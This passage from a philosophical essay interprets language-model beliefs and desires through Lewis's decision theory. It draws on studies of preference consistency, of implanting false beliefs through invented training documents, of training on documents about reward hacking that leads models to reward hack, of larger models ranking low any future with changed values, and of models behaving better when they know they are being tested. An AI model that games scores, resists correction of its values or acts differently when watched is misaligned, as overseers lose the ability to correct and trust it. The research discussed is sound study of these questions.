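A desire should affect more than which option someone picks. If Karl wants his nephew to recover, we expect him to pack the medicine carefully. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested seven models for this kind of effect. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices, and these predicted its answers to new questions 94.4 per cent of the time. They then asked the model to write something, such as an essay or a grant proposal, and told it that a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if its work won a competition. Other models compared the pieces without knowing what had been promised.

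| What Zhou and Ackerman compared | How often the judges preferred work of the first kind |
|---|---|
| Promise of an outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a great effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| Calling the model world-class, against calling it skilled | 61.2% |
| Promise of a harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models could clearly do better work, but a prize they had ranked high didn't lead them to do it. Perhaps they didn't believe in the sponsor. The models did worse work when success would have led to something bad, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but they may have been reacting to harmful words without expecting any harm to follow. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a consistent ranking doesn't show that a model's preferences motivate it elsewhere. This seems right, because we want one assignment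 of beliefs and desires that makes sense of both the model's choices and its writing, and a strong desire for the high-ranked outcomes fits only the choices. An interpreter could preserve the desire by supposing that the model is bad at pursuing it, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this move would preserve any desire. It is more natural to say that the ranking shows which outcome the model judges better when asked.

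Other critics doubt that a model has a single ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven models to choose which of two people a runaway car should kill, to choose between jokes, and to make factual comparisons. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. If a model had one ranking and made only random errors, then whenever it usually chose A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as often as it made either of those choices. Chawla and colleagues found far more violations of this rule than chance allows, even when they kept the wording and order of the options fixed.

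They then supposed that before each choice a model picks one of several consistent rankings at random. On the car dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices corresponded to nearly five rankings, those of a crowd of human volunteers to between two and three, and Gemma 4 31B's to only one. Each ranking isn't necessarily a separate set of values, though, because it also took nearly five to account for OLMo 3 7B's answers about which American cities had more people, a question with a correct answer.

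The models in this study were fairly small, and studies that compare models of different sizes find larger ones more consistent. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) gave six models a survey about the value of clean water. Economists judge such surveys by whether the answers make sense, for example whether fewer people are willing to pay as the price rises. Two older models failed this test when they answered for a household earning $75,000 a year. The two newest passed every such test that could be scored, but they still differed on another test, which checks whether different measures agree.

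Consistency also depends on what one varies. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang and Diggans (2026) found that nine models kept much the same preferences about flights, restaurants and products when the wording and order changed, but the models disagreed with one another. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined whether the results of surveys of models' cultural values reflect the model or the design of the test, and whether a model's answers on a few issues predict its answers on others. They found serious limitations. So there is good evidence that capable models have stable rankings of some things, but much weaker evidence that a single U explains everything they do.

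### Telling a model something and retraining it

A language model's beliefs can change when someone tells it something in conversation or when its developers train it further.

Lewis's model of learning fits a conversation fairly well because the weights stay fixed throughout. We can think of the weights as determining P and U, and of the conversation as the evidence e. If a user mentions that her guest is allergic to nuts, the language model stops recommending the almond cake, and the sensible reading is that it still wants to help her and has learned something about how. Instructions can work the same way. A language model told to sell shoes may want to sell them only because it wants to do as people ask, in which case its desire to sell shoes is derived.

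But models don't always take what they read as evidence. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, for example that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. One method was to put the most convincing case they could write into the model's instructions. The model then used the false claim in its work. But it often gave the claim up when someone challenged it, and its activations differed between the claim and things it took to be true. It was going along with the claim, like the lawyer in court.

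Another method was to train the model on about 40,000 invented documents, such as textbooks and news articles, that treated the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. This had a much deeper effect. The model used the claim in tasks only distantly related to it, such as estimating what bakeries spend on maintenance. It usually maintained the claim through a debate with another model that pointed out contradictions, and its activations for most of the false claims were much like those for true ones.

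The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used this law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a passage. There may be no definite answer to whether it believed the law. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, suggests that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs, which seems right for the gravity model.

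Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to combine the two methods. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false claims, putting each claim in a special slot before its documents, so that the model would come to believe anything in the slot. They then gave it claims it had never seen and counted how often it acted on a claim without mentioning that the claim came from its instructions. On simple questions, the original model did this 9 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and 86 per cent after 10,000. Words such as "false" and "wrong" hardly appeared when they translated the model's activations into vocabulary. The model still abandoned claims under pressure more easily than models trained on a single claim. Also rewarding the model for not mentioning the source raised the figure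 further but, as they acknowledge, made the measure harder to trust.

On Lewis's account, P includes how an agent would respond to evidence, so this training changed P. Before training, the model treated a sentence in the slot as evidence of what someone had written there, and afterwards it treated the same sentence more like an observation. Conditionalising on a conversation could not have made this change, because conditionalising uses the P the agent already has.

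Retraining in general differs from learning from evidence because it adjusts the weights, which determine what the model wants as well as what it believes. The full principle of fit, under which U stays the same when someone takes in evidence, therefore doesn't apply to retraining. Training a model on one claim can also affect more than its belief in that claim. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a smaller model updated related beliefs to fit an implanted claim but also changed unrelated ones, while a larger model left unrelated beliefs alone but didn't always change the related ones. Sutradhar and Roger report that a model trained on a single false claim becomes worse at telling real things from invented ones.

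Wants can change along with beliefs. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents about reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is marked. The documents discussed whether Anthropic's model Claude does this but contained no examples of it. The models then reward hacked more or less, depending on what the documents said. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models identical training in how to behave, but first trained some of them on different documents about the principles their developer wanted them to follow. These models ended up with different values.

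Perhaps Hu's models always wanted to act as Claude would, and the documents changed their beliefs about Claude, so that their desire to cheat was derived. Or perhaps they gained a new basic desire for high scores. In the case of Karl and the gin, we could use better evidence to test whether the change came from belief, since it should then reverse. That test is unreliable here, because Slocum and colleagues found that beliefs from training on documents can survive a long argument. A better test would be to tell the model to work as some other assistant, known for its honesty. If it cheated only because it thought that Claude does, it should stop.

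We presume that people's basic desires stay the same when their beliefs change, because they usually do. This presumption is much weaker when developers retrain a model to change its values. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model so that its choices matched those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its political bias fell even in situations it hadn't met in training. It would be unreasonable to say that the model had always wanted what the assembly wanted and had only lacked information. The researchers also found that larger models are more opposed to having their values changed. The more strongly a model preferred one outcome to another, the lower it tended to rank a future in which it had the opposite preference.

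Researchers also implant beliefs to learn what a model wants, by observing how it responds to evidence it would never normally get. For example, a model that knows someone is testing it may behave better than it otherwise would, so they want to see what it does when it believes nobody is. But if the training that implants the belief also changes the model's wants, the test measures a slightly different agent. Stating the claim in the conversation instead avoids this problem but may not convince the model. This is one reason Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single model that would believe whatever they put in the slot. In early trials it gave them no advantage, because the small model they used often acted as if it believed ordinary instructions anyway.

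### Whose wants?

An interpreter could attribute beliefs and desires to a model's weights, to a single conversation, or to the character that the model presents. Chalmers places lasting attitudes in the weights and momentary ones in the activations, so on his view a model knows where Paris is even when nobody is asking. This works well for facts, since a model that has learned the wrong temperature for baking cakes will use it with every user.

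Wants are less simple, because for some agents a change in text can alter U and retraining can leave it unchanged. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a simulated town whose inhabitants all run on the same language model. Each has a text file that records its history, goals and memories, and the program consults the file when it plans the character's day. One character's file included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and it invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do there. The desire for a party makes excellent sense of this character's behaviour but not of its neighbours', so it can't belong to the weights, which they all share. Editing the file would give the character new basic desires without any retraining. If we replaced the language model and kept the file, the character would presumably still want the party.

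We could still say that the weights have one basic desire, to play whatever character the text calls for, but this desire will fit anything the model does unless we can say in advance which character a text calls for. In the same way, the U that rewards Karl for doing exactly what he does would fit anything he did.

The assistant in an ordinary chatbot falls somewhere between the townspeople and the weights. No file lists its desires, but training has given it a fairly steady character that appears in most conversations. Studies that fit utilities to choices pool answers from many conversations, so they describe this usual character and not any one conversation. The choices that Chawla and colleagues collected might therefore be consistent within each conversation and inconsistent only when pooled. A user who talks to the model once may be talking to an agent with definite wants, even if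 another user asking the same question would meet an agent with different wants.

Lewis's treatment of the defective calculator helps here, because the copies running on the same weights are an obvious choice for a model's kind. If nearly all of them rank one outcome above another, a copy that ranks them the other way has probably made an error. If they split evenly, the weights have no definite preference, but the copy in each conversation may have one.

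Suppose a company's assistant used to avoid questions with unwelcome honest answers, and its developers retrain it to answer them willingly. If we are interpreting a character that persists through retraining, its basic desires have changed, perhaps because it no longer cares so much about pleasing people. If we are interpreting the weights, the old and new weights are two agents with different desires, neither of which has changed what it wants. We can't use whole-life interpretation to choose between these descriptions, because we have to decide whose life we are interpreting before we can apply it.
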